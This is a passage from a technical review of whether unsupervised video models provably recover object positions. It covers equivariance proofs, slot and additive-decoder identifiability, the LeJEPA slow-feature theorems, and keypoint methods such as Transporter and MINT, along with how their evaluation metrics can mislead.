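In some of the CLEVR experiments, though, Longa and Henriques counted an object as learned only if its position error was below 35 pixels. That filter needs labels, so it can't be used on unlabelled video.

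The other two assumptions concern the video itself, and a viewer can usually judge them by watching it. The theorem fails for:

- **Static objects.** The decoder can draw an object that never moves from the location code alone, so nothing forces the latents to encode its position.
- **Identical objects.** Two identical balls produce the same response on the same map, and soft argmax can return a point between them.
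- **Changing backgrounds.** The location code lets the decoder reproduce only the background it saw in training. Longa and Henriques suggest replacing the code with another frame from the same video.

Objects that change their appearance are also a problem. The latents contain only coordinates, so the decoder's weights have to store what each object looks like. If a ball changes colour independently of its position, the coordinates aren't enough to redraw it. Perspective is a milder problem, since a distant ball looks smaller and the encoder may respond to a different part of it. The offset can then vary across the frame, and the correlation may fall slightly below 1.

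### Which networks are equivariant enough

The theorem assumes that soft argmax always follows the peak of the map. In practice, the softmax also gives some weight to empty cells, which don't move with the object. Take an 80-by-80 map with a value of 10 in the object's cell and 0 everywhere else. The object's cell has a weight of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 and the other 6,399 cells have a weight of 1 each, so the object's cell gets only 77% of the total. If the object moves 10 pixels, the latent moves about 7.7. With a value of 15 instead of 10, the latent moves 9.98 pixels.

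Gu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias-Compensated Integral Regression for Human Pose Estimation*, analyse this bias in networks that locate human joints. They found that the bias grows as a map becomes more spread out, and that training led the networks to concentrate nearly all the activity in a few pixels. Training on labelled joints penalised the bias directly. An autoencoder has no such penalty, and its decoder could use the location code to undo a mild shrinkage towards the centre, so a correct reconstruction doesn't prove that the latents have the right scale.

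Convolutional networks also lose equivariance when they reduce the resolution of their maps. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives a small example. Keeping the larger number of each pair in the signal 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 gives 1, 3, 5. If the signal shifts by one place, the same operation gives 2, 4, 6, which isn't a shifted copy of the first result. The three-body encoder that Gupta and colleagues used moves its filter in steps of five pixels, so its map shifts cleanly only when a ball moves by a multiple of five pixels.

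The edges of the frame cause another problem. Most convolutional networks surround the image with zeros, and *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) points out that the zeros a unit receives can reveal its location. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) found that large receptive fields make this information available throughout the image. A network can then respond differently to the same ball in different places. Longa and Henriques avoided the problem by keeping their squares far from the edge, which isn't possible in most real videos.

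The argument doesn't apply to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let all the patches exchange information. According to *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), vision transformers lack the built-in assumptions of convolutional networks and are even more sensitive to shifts. V-JEPA 2 is a vision transformer, so any correspondence between its latents and object positions has to come from training.

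### Decoders that draw objects separately

Other proofs, which don't require convolutions, cover models that reserve a slot for each object. They show that if the decoder composes the picture object by object, each slot must represent a single object.

In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) make two assumptions about how the true scene produces the image. The first, compositionality, is that each pixel depends on at most one object. The second, irreducibility, is that no object can be split into parts that vary independently.

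They define independence by counting the ways in which a group of pixels can change. Suppose a ball's only properties are its x and y coordinates. The left half of the ball can change in two independent ways, and so can the right half. Both halves depend on the same x and y, so the whole ball can still change in only two ways, not four, and the halves count as one object. Two separate balls can change in 2 + 2 = 4 ways, so they count as two objects.

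The theorem applies to a model that encodes the scene without losing information, uses exactly as many latents as the scene has variables, and has a compositional decoder. Each slot in such a model must contain all the variables of one object and no information about the other objects.

To see why, suppose the scene contains two balls and the model has two slots with two numbers each. If one slot drew half of each ball, it would need both balls' coordinates, which is four numbers, but it has room for only two. The missing information would have to come from the other slot, so some pixels would depend on both slots and the decoder wouldn't be compositional.

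Both conditions on the model can be measured without labels. Reconstruction error shows whether the model has lost information. For compositionality, Brady and colleagues multiply each pixel's sensitivity to one slot by its sensitivity to another, then add up the products over all pixels and pairs of slots. The total is zero only if no pixel depends on two slots.

They trained 180 models on synthetic data, and those with low values on both measures separated the objects. Three existing types of model showed the same general trend on images of simple shapes. But the counting argument doesn't apply to those models, because they had 16 numbers per slot for objects with only five properties. Their slots also contained some information about other objects.

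Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, use a weaker condition. Their decoder draws one picture per object and adds the pictures together:

image = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

Suppose z₁ and z₂ are the heights of two balls, and a model tries to mix them by learning latents a and b with z₁ = a + b and z₂ = a − b. The image is then f₁(a + b) + f₂(a − b). For this to be a sum of one picture that depends on a and another that depends on b, its mixed second derivative has to be zero:

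∂²image/∂a∂b = f₁″(a + b) − f₂″(a − b) = 0

This would have to hold at every pixel, which is impossible if the balls affect different pixels and the second derivatives aren't zero. So the model can't mix the heights. If the pictures changed linearly with height, both second derivatives would be zero and mixing would be possible. The theorem therefore requires the true decoder to be sufficiently nonlinear. It also requires the training data to connect any two arrangements of the objects by a continuous path, so that a slot doesn't switch objects halfway.

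Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on images of two balls moving in two dimensions. They scored how well a regression tree could predict each ball's position from its own block of latents. The additive decoder scored 92.2 out of 100 and an ordinary decoder scored 53.9. When the balls' positions depended on each other, the scores were 99.9 and 78.1. Both decoders had very small reconstruction errors, so good reconstruction doesn't by itself show that a model has separated the objects.

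Neither proof fully covers occlusion. When one ball partly hides another, the pixels along the border depend on both, and Lachapelle and colleagues removed such images from their data. They also exclude indistinguishable objects. Their theorem doesn't apply to many slot models because the decoders use masks that compete for each pixel, so the final image is not a simple sum.

*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) shows that both results are special cases of a more general theorem. The theorem holds even when objects affect each other's appearance, for example through reflections, as long as the parts of a single object interact in more complex ways than separate objects do. In *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention*, Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024) seek similar guarantees from a probabilistic version of slot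 attention, the usual method for assigning parts of an image to slots.

### Position within a slot

These decoder proofs establish which slot represents the ball, but not how the slot encodes the ball's position. They guarantee recovery of each object's variables only up to a smooth, reversible function. If a ball has a position (x, y) and a colour c, its slot could contain (x + c, y, c) or (x + y², y, c) and still satisfy the theorems. In the first case, a change of colour would look like a movement. In the second, the position can be recovered, but not by a linear readout.

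Lachapelle and colleagues illustrate this with two balls, which the model separates but may use different axes to locate. They chose scores that allow for this. When the balls could move only vertically, they used a rank correlation, which ignores any warp that preserves the order of the heights. The regression tree can also undo nonlinear warps. A score of 99.9 therefore supports the claim that each block contains its ball's position, but not the claim that any latent equals a pixel coordinate.

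Separating the properties within a slot takes further assumptions, which in some proofs concern how objects move. In *LinSlot*, Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) instead use still images. They assume that a slot is a sum of contributions from properties such as colour, shape and size, and that the values of each property form a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, they prove that the properties can be recovered up to their order and a constant shift.

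Applied to position, the proof by Gandhi and colleagues would leave only an unknown offset, but its assumptions fit position poorly. A ball can be anywhere in the frame, so its positions need not form clusters as colours such as red and blue may. The proof also takes the slots as given. The theorems about decoders allow any smooth recoding of a slot, and most recodings would destroy the sum that the proof relies on.

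A model can instead store position separately by design. *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) divides each slot into 60 numbers for appearance and 4 for location and extent. The model computes those 4 numbers from a fixed code for the image coordinates of the patches that the slot attends to, and the decoder uses only them to place the object. The appearance features come from DINOv2, a pretrained network whose features normally carry position as well, so Paudel and colleagues removed its positional code.

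There is no accompanying proof that the 4 numbers match the object's position, and they aren't in pixels. But Paudel and colleagues can calculate what the numbers would be if a slot attended to only one patch. Repeating this for every patch gives a table for converting latents to image locations without labels. The table shows where the slot is attending, which may be some distance from the object's centre.

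## Proofs that rest on how objects move

A network that compresses a whole frame into one vector lacks the equivariant steps and separate slots that the previous proofs rely on. Any guarantee about its latents must therefore come from the video itself, and some proofs derive one from how objects move between frames.

### Why separate frames aren't enough

If a model sees the frames of a video in no particular order, its decoder can undo any reversible recoding of the latents. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that requiring the latents to be statistically independent, as a ball's horizontal and vertical positions often are, is not enough to determine which recoding the model learns.

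Locatello and colleagues proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Any set of two or more independent latents has infinitely many scrambled versions that produce exactly the same data. Changing one true variable changes every scrambled latent, as *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains.

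A twist used by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero gives a simple example. A ball's position is measured from the centre of the frame, in standard deviations, and its two coordinates are assumed to be independent and Gaussian. The twist rotates each position around the centre by 180 degrees times its distance from the centre. A ball at (0.5, 0) turns through 90 degrees and ends up at (0, 0.5), while a ball at (1, 0) ends up at (−1, 0). Positions at the same distance from the centre all turn by the same angle, so the twisted positions have the same Gaussian distribution as the true ones. A decoder that untwists them before drawing produces the same frames, equally often, as a decoder that uses the true positions.

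The theorem rules out a guarantee of finding the true variables, but a model may still find them. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem covers only independent latents, although a similar result probably holds for dependent ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that real data may have structure that leads some models to the true variables.

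### What the order of the frames adds

The twist is easier to detect in a video. If the ball moves from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), the twisted positions are at angles of 180 and 198 degrees and about 0.34 apart, more than three times the original distance of 0.1. A loss that penalises large changes between neighbouring frames therefore favours the untwisted latents.

*Learning to Linearize Under Uncertainty* (Goroshin, Mathieu and LeCun, 2015) uses a related method in which a network predicts the next latents by continuing at constant speed, as 2z_t − z_{t−1}, and decodes the result into a frame. A further penalty discourages the latents from following a curved path. On its own, this penalty would allow latents that increase steadily with time whatever the frame shows, so the network also has to predict pixels. The paper does not prove that the latents recover position, and the constant-speed rule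 still allows them to be an affine map of the position.

### Changes of known size

Another approach is to show the model changes of known size. Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023), in *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning*, describe a theorem by Ahuja and colleagues about pairs of images in which one variable shifts by a known amount δ. Training adjusts an encoder f to minimise

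(f(first image) + δ − f(second image))²

If the shifts cover every variable and different scenes never look the same, the best encoder recovers the variables up to their order, a scale for each one and a constant offset.

If the δ in the loss is the true shift in pixels, the scale is also known, but the offset isn't.

Mansouri and colleagues' summary requires only one shift per variable, but one shift size does not rule out a distorted latent. A latent equal to x + sin(2πx/10) rises by exactly 10 whenever the object moves 10 pixels, just as x does. Adding 7-pixel shifts rules out such distortions at whole-pixel positions, because a wobble that repeats every 10 pixels and every 7 pixels also repeats every pixel (3 × 7 − 2 × 10 = 1) and so has the same value at all of those positions.

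Identical objects cause a more serious problem. If four identical balls sit at the corners of a square, a quarter turn moves each ball into its neighbour's place and leaves the image unchanged, so the encoder must give the same latents as before. Somewhere during the turn, the latents must jump from one ball to another. Mansouri and colleagues found that, with k identical balls, the average correlation between an ordinary encoder's latents and the true positions was at most 1/k. They fixed this by separating the objects into slots and finding the slot that had changed. Because every slot uses the same encoder, this method also needs k times fewer kinds of shift.

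Knowing an object's displacement between frames is close to having position labels, because adding up the displacements gives the object's entire path relative to its starting point. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, each frame comes with an action that equals the dot's displacement. A network trained to infer the action from two frames encoded the dot's position well at every noise level, but in scenes with three dots it captured only the one that the actions controlled.

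### The world in the LeJEPA proof

Klindt and colleagues don't need known shifts, but they make strong assumptions about the world. It has N variables, such as the coordinates of objects, and an unknown process turns them into frames. The variables satisfy three conditions:

1. They are independent of one another, and so are their changes.
2. Their distribution is the same in every frame.
3. Each variable's next value is a function of its current value, plus noise that doesn't depend on the current value.

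The main theorem also assumes that each variable z is Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, and moves according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η

Here z′ is the variable's value in the next frame, η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ is the correlation between a variable's values in neighbouring frames, assumed to be the same for every variable. With ρ = 0.9, a ball one standard deviation to the right of the centre will on average be 0.9 standard deviations to the right in the next frame. The ball moves randomly, with a weak pull towards the centre.

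The learner is LeJEPA, a JEPA without a predictor. Write h(z) for the latents it computes from the frame that shows z. Its objective has two parts:

- Alignment minimises the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², the squared change in the latents between neighbouring frames.
- A regulariser prevents collapse, as in LeWorldModel, by pushing the latents towards a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction.

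The theorem treats the Gaussian requirement as exactly satisfied.

### Why distortion lowers the correlation

For a latent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared change from one frame to the next is 2 − 2r, where r is the correlation between its values in consecutive frames. Alignment therefore favours latents with a high r.

A latent equal to z has r = ρ. A quadratic latent such as (z² − 1)/√2 does worse, with r = ρ². This is because the next value of z², averaged over the noise, is ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²), so the average next value of z² − 1 is ρ² times its current value.

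Klindt and colleagues extend this to any distortion by splitting the latent into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, using a family of functions called Hermite polynomials. The parts don't correlate with one another, even between frames. A part of degree d keeps a correlation of ρᵈ, so

r = w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the parts' shares of the variance, which sum to 1. With ρ = 0.9:

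| Latent | Correlation between frames | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 80% linear, 20% quadratic | 0.882 | 0.236 |
| Quadratic | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Cubic | 0.729 | 0.542 |

Any nonlinear distortion lowers the correlation, so the latents with the highest correlation are linear functions of the true variables. They must also have equal spread in every direction, which leaves only a rotation or reflection undetermined.

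### The four theorems

Klindt and colleagues prove four results, which they checked in the proof assistant Lean with some standard lemmas entered as axioms.

1. In the Gaussian world, the alignment loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N. The latents reach this minimum only if they are a rotation or reflection of the true variables.
2. Among worlds that satisfy the three conditions, only Gaussian variables guarantee linear recovery. This theorem requires the latents to be uncorrelated with variance 1, but not to be Gaussian.
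3. If training nearly reaches the minimum, the latents are nearly a rotation or reflection of the true variables.
4. If the latents are an exact rotation or reflection, planning with them gives the same actions and cost as planning with the true variables, for any cost that rotation doesn't change.

In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear readout recovered up to 2,048 variables with an R² above 0.999. At 4,096 variables, this required a larger training batch.

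The theorems don't directly cover video prediction models, because LeJEPA compares the latents of two frames without predicting one from the other. Klindt and colleagues added a predictor in a simulation with eight variables, and R² hardly changed. It was 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a small neural network. They have no proof for the neural network, which could in principle compensate for a distortion of the latents.

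### How close is nearly?

The third theorem uses two measures of imperfect training. The alignment gap δ (not the shift δ above) is the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds the best value for latents with the same total variance. The whitening error ε measures how far the latents' covariance is from that of uncorrelated variables with variance 1. The total squared error, after the best rotation, is at most

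D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

For δ = 0.01, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.9:

- D = 0.01/0.18 ≈ 0.056
- (0.01 + 0.056)² ≈ 0.004
- the bound is about 0.06.

If the variables are a ball's two coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, the typical distance between the true and recovered positions is at most √0.06 × 20 ≈ 4.9 pixels. This is the error after finding the best rotation and converting to pixels, both of which require labels.

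The bound is much weaker when neighbouring frames are very similar. With ρ = 0.99 and the same δ and ε, it rises to about 0.77, or 17.5 pixels. This is partly because the minimum loss for two variables falls from 0.4 to 0.04, so a gap of 0.01 is a larger fraction of it.

### Can the training loss replace labels?

Klindt and colleagues describe the training loss as a reliable proxy for recovery, which would be very useful for unlabelled video because the loss is always available. Their evidence comes from simulations in which they knew ρ, and the plots include only runs that reached an R² above 0.9.

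The alignment gap depends on ρ, which is unknown for an unlabelled video. Suppose each latent has variance 1 and an alignment loss of 0.2. If ρ = 0.9, then 0.2 is the minimum loss and the latents are linear. If ρ = 0.95, the minimum is 0.1, so the gap is 0.1 per latent and D is at least 1.05. The bound is then larger than the variance of the variable, so it guarantees nothing. A suitably weakened version of the twist would produce this second case by lowering a ball's correlation from 0.95 to 0.9 while keeping the latents Gaussian.

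The highest correlation any encoder reaches is a lower bound on ρ, but a better encoder may exist. On a single video, the loss can still help compare training runs, since ρ is the same for all of them, but the comparison is reliable only if the assumptions about the world hold.

### The robot arm

The most realistic test with known variables uses Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on pairs of 64-by-64-pixel images. When they sampled the joint angles from the assumed random walk, a linear readout recovered the angles with an R² of 0.95 for ρ between 0.9 and 0.99.

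They then used angles from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy controlled the arm, taken from the LeWorldModel dataset. The table shows R² for different intervals between the paired frames.

| Frames apart | Latents from angles | Shoulder angle from latents | Wrist angle from latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
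| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Linear readability means predicting the angles from the latents, which gave an R² of about 0.8 for both joints at a separation of eight frames. Klindt and colleagues report that R² never exceeds 0.5, but that figure is for predicting the latents from the angles.

They present the drop as consistent with the second theorem, but several other things changed too. The two joints had different correlations between frames. In 13.6% of cases, the shoulder had turned more than half a circle from zero, and no encoder could distinguish angles a full turn apart because they look identical. Every encoder was also tested on images with Gaussian angles, so those trained on the policy's movements faced an unfamiliar distribution.

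The test also doesn't measure position in the image. If both segments of the arm have length L, the tip's horizontal position is L·cos θ₀ + L·cos(θ₀ + θ₁), where θ₀ and θ₁ are the joint angles. When the arm is straight, the tip has the same horizontal position at θ₀ = −60° and θ₀ = 60°. A model could therefore recover both angles perfectly even if a linear readout failed to recover the tip's position.

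### Which direction is position?

Even when the first theorem holds exactly, it doesn't identify the latent that contains a ball's horizontal position. Suppose the true variables are the position x and the ball's brightness c, both scaled to variance 1. The model could learn

- latent 1 = (x + c)/√2
- latent 2 = (x − c)/√2

The sum of the latents divided by √2 is exactly x, but nothing in the loss distinguishes this combination from any other. Finding it requires position labels or a test that changes only the position. The scale is also unknown, because a variance of 1 doesn't determine how many pixels one standard deviation covers. So the theorem supports reading position linearly from the latents, but not treating a particular latent as equal to the position.

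In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) found a clear case of mixing in a visual control task. A nonlinear readout recovered the state from one JEPA's latents with an R² of 0.989. But when they matched each latent with one true variable, the average rank correlation was only 0.485.

### Counting the variables

The theorems assume that the number of latents, M, equals the number of true variables, N. Klindt and colleagues estimate N without labels from the covariance of the latents. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix (the variances along its principal axes), the participation ratio is

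PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Four equal eigenvalues give a PR of 4. If one of the four is zero, the PR is 3. The method is to train models with increasing M and find the largest M for which the PR equals M.

| True number | Latents in the model | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 6.00 |
| 8 | 8 | 7.99 |
| 8 | 12 | 7.99 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.98 |

Training one large model isn't enough. In the simulation with two variables, the spare latents encoded nonlinear functions of those variables, and the ratio rose to almost 4.

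Both tests used simulated data that met the assumptions. On a real video, the count would also include changes in lighting, colour and camera angle. A count of four would fit two balls moving in two dimensions, but it would also fit one ball moving in two dimensions while its size and brightness change.

### Slow backgrounds and fast objects

The proof needs all the variables to change at similar speeds. Suppose a slow ball's position has a correlation of 0.95 between frames and a fast ball's position has a correlation of 0.85. The square of the slow ball's position has a correlation of 0.95² ≈ 0.90, which is still higher than the fast ball's. With only two latents, alignment therefore favours encoding the slow ball's position and its square, and leaving out the fast ball. Klindt and colleagues saw this substitution in their experiments.

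The extreme case is a background that stays the same within each clip. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* shows that latents that copy fixed background noise can reach a total loss of exactly zero, because the noise differs enough between clips to satisfy a regulariser on variance and covariance. Latents that encode a ball's position with ρ = 0.9 would have an alignment loss of 0.2 per coordinate. So on such videos, the run with the lowest loss may ignore the ball.

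*H-JEPA* (2026) points out that the existence of a zero-loss solution doesn't prove that training favors it, and develops a stronger argument. Its analysis can't distinguish a predictably moving distraction, such as a clock or a fan, from the background.

*Contrast encodes inductive bias* tests a remedy for contrastive models like the one Biza and colleagues used for C-SWM, taking all the false continuations from the same clip as the true one. With this change, probe errors under fixed noise stayed close to those of networks trained with labels, both for a simulated dot and for videos of a real pendulum. Each clip has to cover a representative range of the motion, and noise that changes over roughly the length of a clip remains a problem.

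### Bouncing, colliding and steered objects

**Bouncing.** Take a ball that bounces between walls at x = 0 and x = 80, at a constant speed s that varies from clip to clip. It spends the same amount of time everywhere, so its positions are evenly spread and not Gaussian. At any x it is equally likely to be moving left or right, so the average next value of cos(πx/80) is

½cos(π(x + s)/80) + ½cos(π(x − s)/80) = cos(πs/80)·cos(πx/80)

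This also holds at the walls, because the cosine is symmetric there. If the speeds vary smoothly over a range of a few pixels per frame, no other feature with variance 1 has a higher correlation between frames. A model that only has to keep the variance at 1 therefore learns a multiple of this cosine instead of x.

The cosine changes by 0.39 when the ball moves from x = 35 to x = 45, but by only 0.08 when it moves from x = 0 to x = 10. Even so, a linear readout of x has an R² of 0.986. Its typical error is 2.8 pixels, rising to 7.6 pixels at the walls. R² can therefore be high even when there is a substantial warp near the edges of the frame.

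Forcing the latents to be Gaussian wouldn't make them linear functions of position either, because a linear function of evenly spread positions is evenly spread, not Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues give a second proof for very small random steps. It instead requires the latents to have the same distribution as the true variables, whatever that distribution is. The best smooth, reversible encoder then preserves all distances. If positions were spread evenly over a square, the latents would match them except for possible quarter turns and mirror images, but this method requires knowing the distribution in advance.

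A single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. If the encoder receives several frames, velocity becomes another variable, and the next position depends on both position and velocity, which violates the independence condition.

Two balls that collide aren't independent, since they can't overlap and each can change the other's path. If the balls are small, the effect on their positions may be minor. For two balls 10 pixels wide in an 80-by-80-pixel frame, the ban on overlap excludes only about 6% of possible arrangements. Klindt and colleagues leave dependent variables as an open question, so there is no bound on the error this causes.

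When a controller steers an object toward a goal, the object's positions tend to concentrate in a few places, as they did under the Reacher policy. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting training data with movements that resemble a random walk with the same speed in every direction, which is possible with a robot but not with existing footage.

Liu and colleagues prove that a JEPA that receives actions, such as recorded steering commands, can recover each variable separately if the actions change the dynamics in enough different ways. The proof requires at least 2d + 1 actions for d variables, or five for a ball with two coordinates. This removes the rotation, but each latent can still be a nonlinear warp of its variable, and which latent matches which variable remains unknown.

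In Liu and colleagues' Gaussian model, the actions have to change both the average movement and the amount of noise. If a joystick only pushes the ball in different directions with the same noise, half the rows of the matrix in their proof are zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. In their simulations, recovery also got worse when actions changed only the average movement or only the noise. When actions changed both, increasing the number of actions from five to fifty raised the average correlation from 0.86 to 0.96.

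## Experiments that compare learned coordinates with known positions

A proof describes the best solution to an idealised training problem, which a real network may not reach. Experiments in a simulator can show how close a particular network came, because the simulator records every object's position. Researchers have trained several models without those records, then compared the image coordinates the models output with the true positions.

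A model outputs its points in no particular order, and often outputs more points than there are objects, so the comparison needs a rule for matching points to objects.

### How the matching rule changes the score

Suppose two balls, each 9 pixels wide, cross the frame in opposite directions at different heights. Over 41 frames, one moves from x = 4 to x = 44 and the other from x = 44 to x = 4. A model outputs two points with one of three faults. The table shows the average horizontal error in pixels under three matching rules, and the share of frames that pass under a fourth rule.

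| Fault | Nearest point in each frame | Same point for the whole clip | Same point, after fitting a line | Any point on the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points 3 pixels to the right | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 100% |
| Points at half scale, x/2 + 12 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0 | 41% |
| Points swap balls halfway | 0 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 100% |

In the last row, one point always follows whichever ball is on the left. It moves to the middle of the frame and back, so its horizontal coordinate has zero correlation with that of either ball. The nearest-point rule gives it a perfect score because the rule can choose a different point in every frame.

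To test whether a particular latent equals the position in pixels, an experiment has to fix which latent stands for which coordinate and compare the values without fitting a line. Fitting a line first tests only whether the position can be read linearly from the latent. Counting the frames in which a point falls on the ball misses any error smaller than the ball.

### Moving features between frames

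The network in *Unsupervised Learning of Object Keypoints for Perception and Control*, called Transporter, trains on pairs of frames that are 1 to 20 steps apart. It computes a feature map Φ and a set of keypoints for each frame, and draws a map H with a Gaussian blob at every keypoint. It then combines the two frames:

(1 − H_source)·(1 − H_target)·Φ_source + H_target·Φ_target

Another small network turns the result into a picture, and training compares this picture with the target frame.

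The left-hand term erases and the right-hand term pastes. Pasting works whenever the blob covers the moving object, so the keypoint can be slightly to one side without affecting the result.

The Transporter team tested the network on three Atari games (Pong, Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man) and a simulated task with four blocks. For the games, they extracted the true positions from the emulator's memory using handwritten rules for each game. They set the number of keypoints to the largest number of moving objects in each environment.

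The matching rule was strict in some ways. The team fitted no regression, and they paired keypoint trajectories with object trajectories one to one. They rejected any pair whose average distance was above a threshold. They then reported precision (the share of keypoint trajectories with a matching object) and recall (the share of object trajectories with a matching keypoint) for trajectories of 1 to 200 frames (about 13 seconds).

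The baselines were the landmarks of Zhang and colleagues and an earlier keypoint network by Jakab and colleagues. Jakab's network gives its decoder the keypoint maps and the source features but doesn't erase and paste features. Transporter scored higher than both in every environment except Ms. Pac-Man, where Jakab's network was slightly better on short trajectories and about equal on long ones. In Pong, Transporter scored 100%.

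However, the threshold for Pong was 0.20 in coordinates that run from −1 to 1. In a frame 128 pixels wide, that is 12.8 pixels, far larger than the ball. A score of 100% on Pong therefore means that every average error was below 12.8 pixels, and keypoints that were all consistently 10 pixels off would also score 100%. The threshold for Ms. Pac-Man and the blocks was 0.15, or 9.6 pixels.

Averaging over the trajectory can also hide a swap. If a keypoint follows the right object exactly for 180 frames and then spends 20 frames on another object 60 pixels away, the average distance is 6 pixels. With single-frame trajectories, a swap does not increase the distance. The measure also skips frames in which the object is absent, so where a keypoint goes after its object leaves does not affect the result.

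Li, Torralba and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Discovery in Physical Systems from Videos*, applied Transporter to videos of five coloured balls, some joined by invisible springs or rods. They write that the keypoints track the balls accurately, but they report errors for the connections between balls, not for the keypoint positions. Their model's estimates of hidden quantities, such as the natural length of a spring, correlated strongly with the true values. This is indirect evidence about position, since a spring's length is a distance between two balls, but it can't establish the scale, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

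Li and colleagues also had to train a separate keypoint network for each number of balls, so someone would have to count the moving objects in an unlabelled video first.

### Keypoints with a model of their motion

Minderer, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Learning of Object Structure and Dynamics from Videos*, redraw each frame from its keypoints and one reference frame. The reference frame supplies the scene's appearance, so the keypoints have to encode what has moved. A stochastic dynamics model then predicts a range of possible next keypoint coordinates. Because it works with coordinates, errors in predicted pixels don't feed into later predictions.

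One of the training penalties discourages several keypoints from settling on one object. As Younes, Schaub-Meyer and Chalvatzaki (2023) describe it in *Entropy-driven Unsupervised Keypoint Representation Learning in Videos*, the penalty subtracts each keypoint's average position from its trajectory and compares the results for every pair of keypoints:

penalty = exp(−d/σ)

Here d is the mean squared distance between the two centred trajectories, and σ sets how quickly the penalty falls as d grows. Two points on the same sliding box have d = 0, so they receive the maximum penalty of 1. Points on two stationary objects, or on two objects that move side by side, also have d = 0, so in these cases the penalty discourages having one keypoint per object.

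Minderer and colleagues used sports videos, recordings of people and simulated control tasks. They report that their keypoints worked better than unstructured latents on several tasks that depend on motion, including object tracking.

### Keypoints placed by entropy

Younes and colleagues' own method, MINT, doesn't redraw the frame. It measures how varied the colours are around each pixel with the entropy −Σ p·ln p, where p is the share of each colour value in a 3-by-3 patch. Leaving aside some smoothing, a patch of one colour has an entropy of 0. A patch on an edge, with six dark pixels and three bright ones, has an entropy of

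−(2/3)·ln(2/3) − (1/3)·ln(1/3) ≈ 0.64

Each keypoint covers a small round area, and the main loss is the share of the frame's total entropy that these areas leave uncovered. A related loss rewards covering the places where entropy has risen since the previous frame. Other terms encourage each keypoint to stay with the same pattern, keep the keypoints apart and switch off those that add little.

Entropy is high at edges and textures, which needn't be near an object's centre. Without the regularising terms, MINT's keypoints gathered around the edges of objects; with them, the keypoints moved towards the centres. MINT also has difficulty with transparent objects and objects the same colour as the background.

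Younes and colleagues trained each method on 20 videos from CLEVRER, a simulated dataset of moving and stationary objects, and tested it on 100 others. They counted an object as detected if any keypoint was on its mask, the pixels that the object occupies. They counted it as tracked if the same keypoint was on its mask in two consecutive frames. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Method | Objects detected | Objects tracked | Keypoints on no object |
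|---|---|---|---|
| MINT | 85.5% | 83.8% | 0.9 |
| MINT without regularisers | 91.8% | 89.7% | 6.8 |
| MINT, coverage losses only, 25 keypoints | 95.1% | 92.9% | 6.8 |
| MINT, coverage losses only, 10 keypoints | 87.9% | 84.7% | 1.7 |
| Transporter | 78.7% | 74.5% | 18.4 |
| Transporter, smaller receptive field | 83.2% | 79.4% | 16.3 |
| Minderer and colleagues, re-implemented | 56.7% | 54.3% | 18.1 |

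MINT puts far fewer keypoints on the background than the two earlier methods, which is its clearest advantage over them. MINT and Transporter differ by 7 points in detection, which is less than each method's reported spread of about 11 or 12 points.

Detection also becomes easier with more keypoints. With the same losses, using 25 keypoints instead of 10 raised the score from 87.9% to 95.1%. Even points placed without using the video would detect some objects. A fixed 5-by-5 grid in a 480-by-320-pixel frame has one point per 6,144 pixels, so a randomly placed 40-by-40-pixel object would contain a grid point 1,600/6,144 ≈ 26% of the time. If the object were stationary, the grid would track it too. A keypoint could also be up to 20 pixels from the centre of an object that size along each axis and still detect it.

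Two consecutive frames are a weak test of tracking. A version of MINT trained with only the single-image losses still tracked 82.6% of objects, compared with 83.8% for the full method. In the earlier example of two balls, the swap would cause an error in only one of the 40 pairs of frames, so the tracking score would still be 97.5%.

For several points on one object, Younes and colleagues use a separate measure. It compares the object's area A with the area that its n keypoints should cover, at a fixed area a per keypoint:

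|A − a·n| / A

The measure rises when an object has too few or too many keypoints. A model with no keypoints on any object would score 1, which is better than MINT's 1.12. Younes and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measure together with the detection score.

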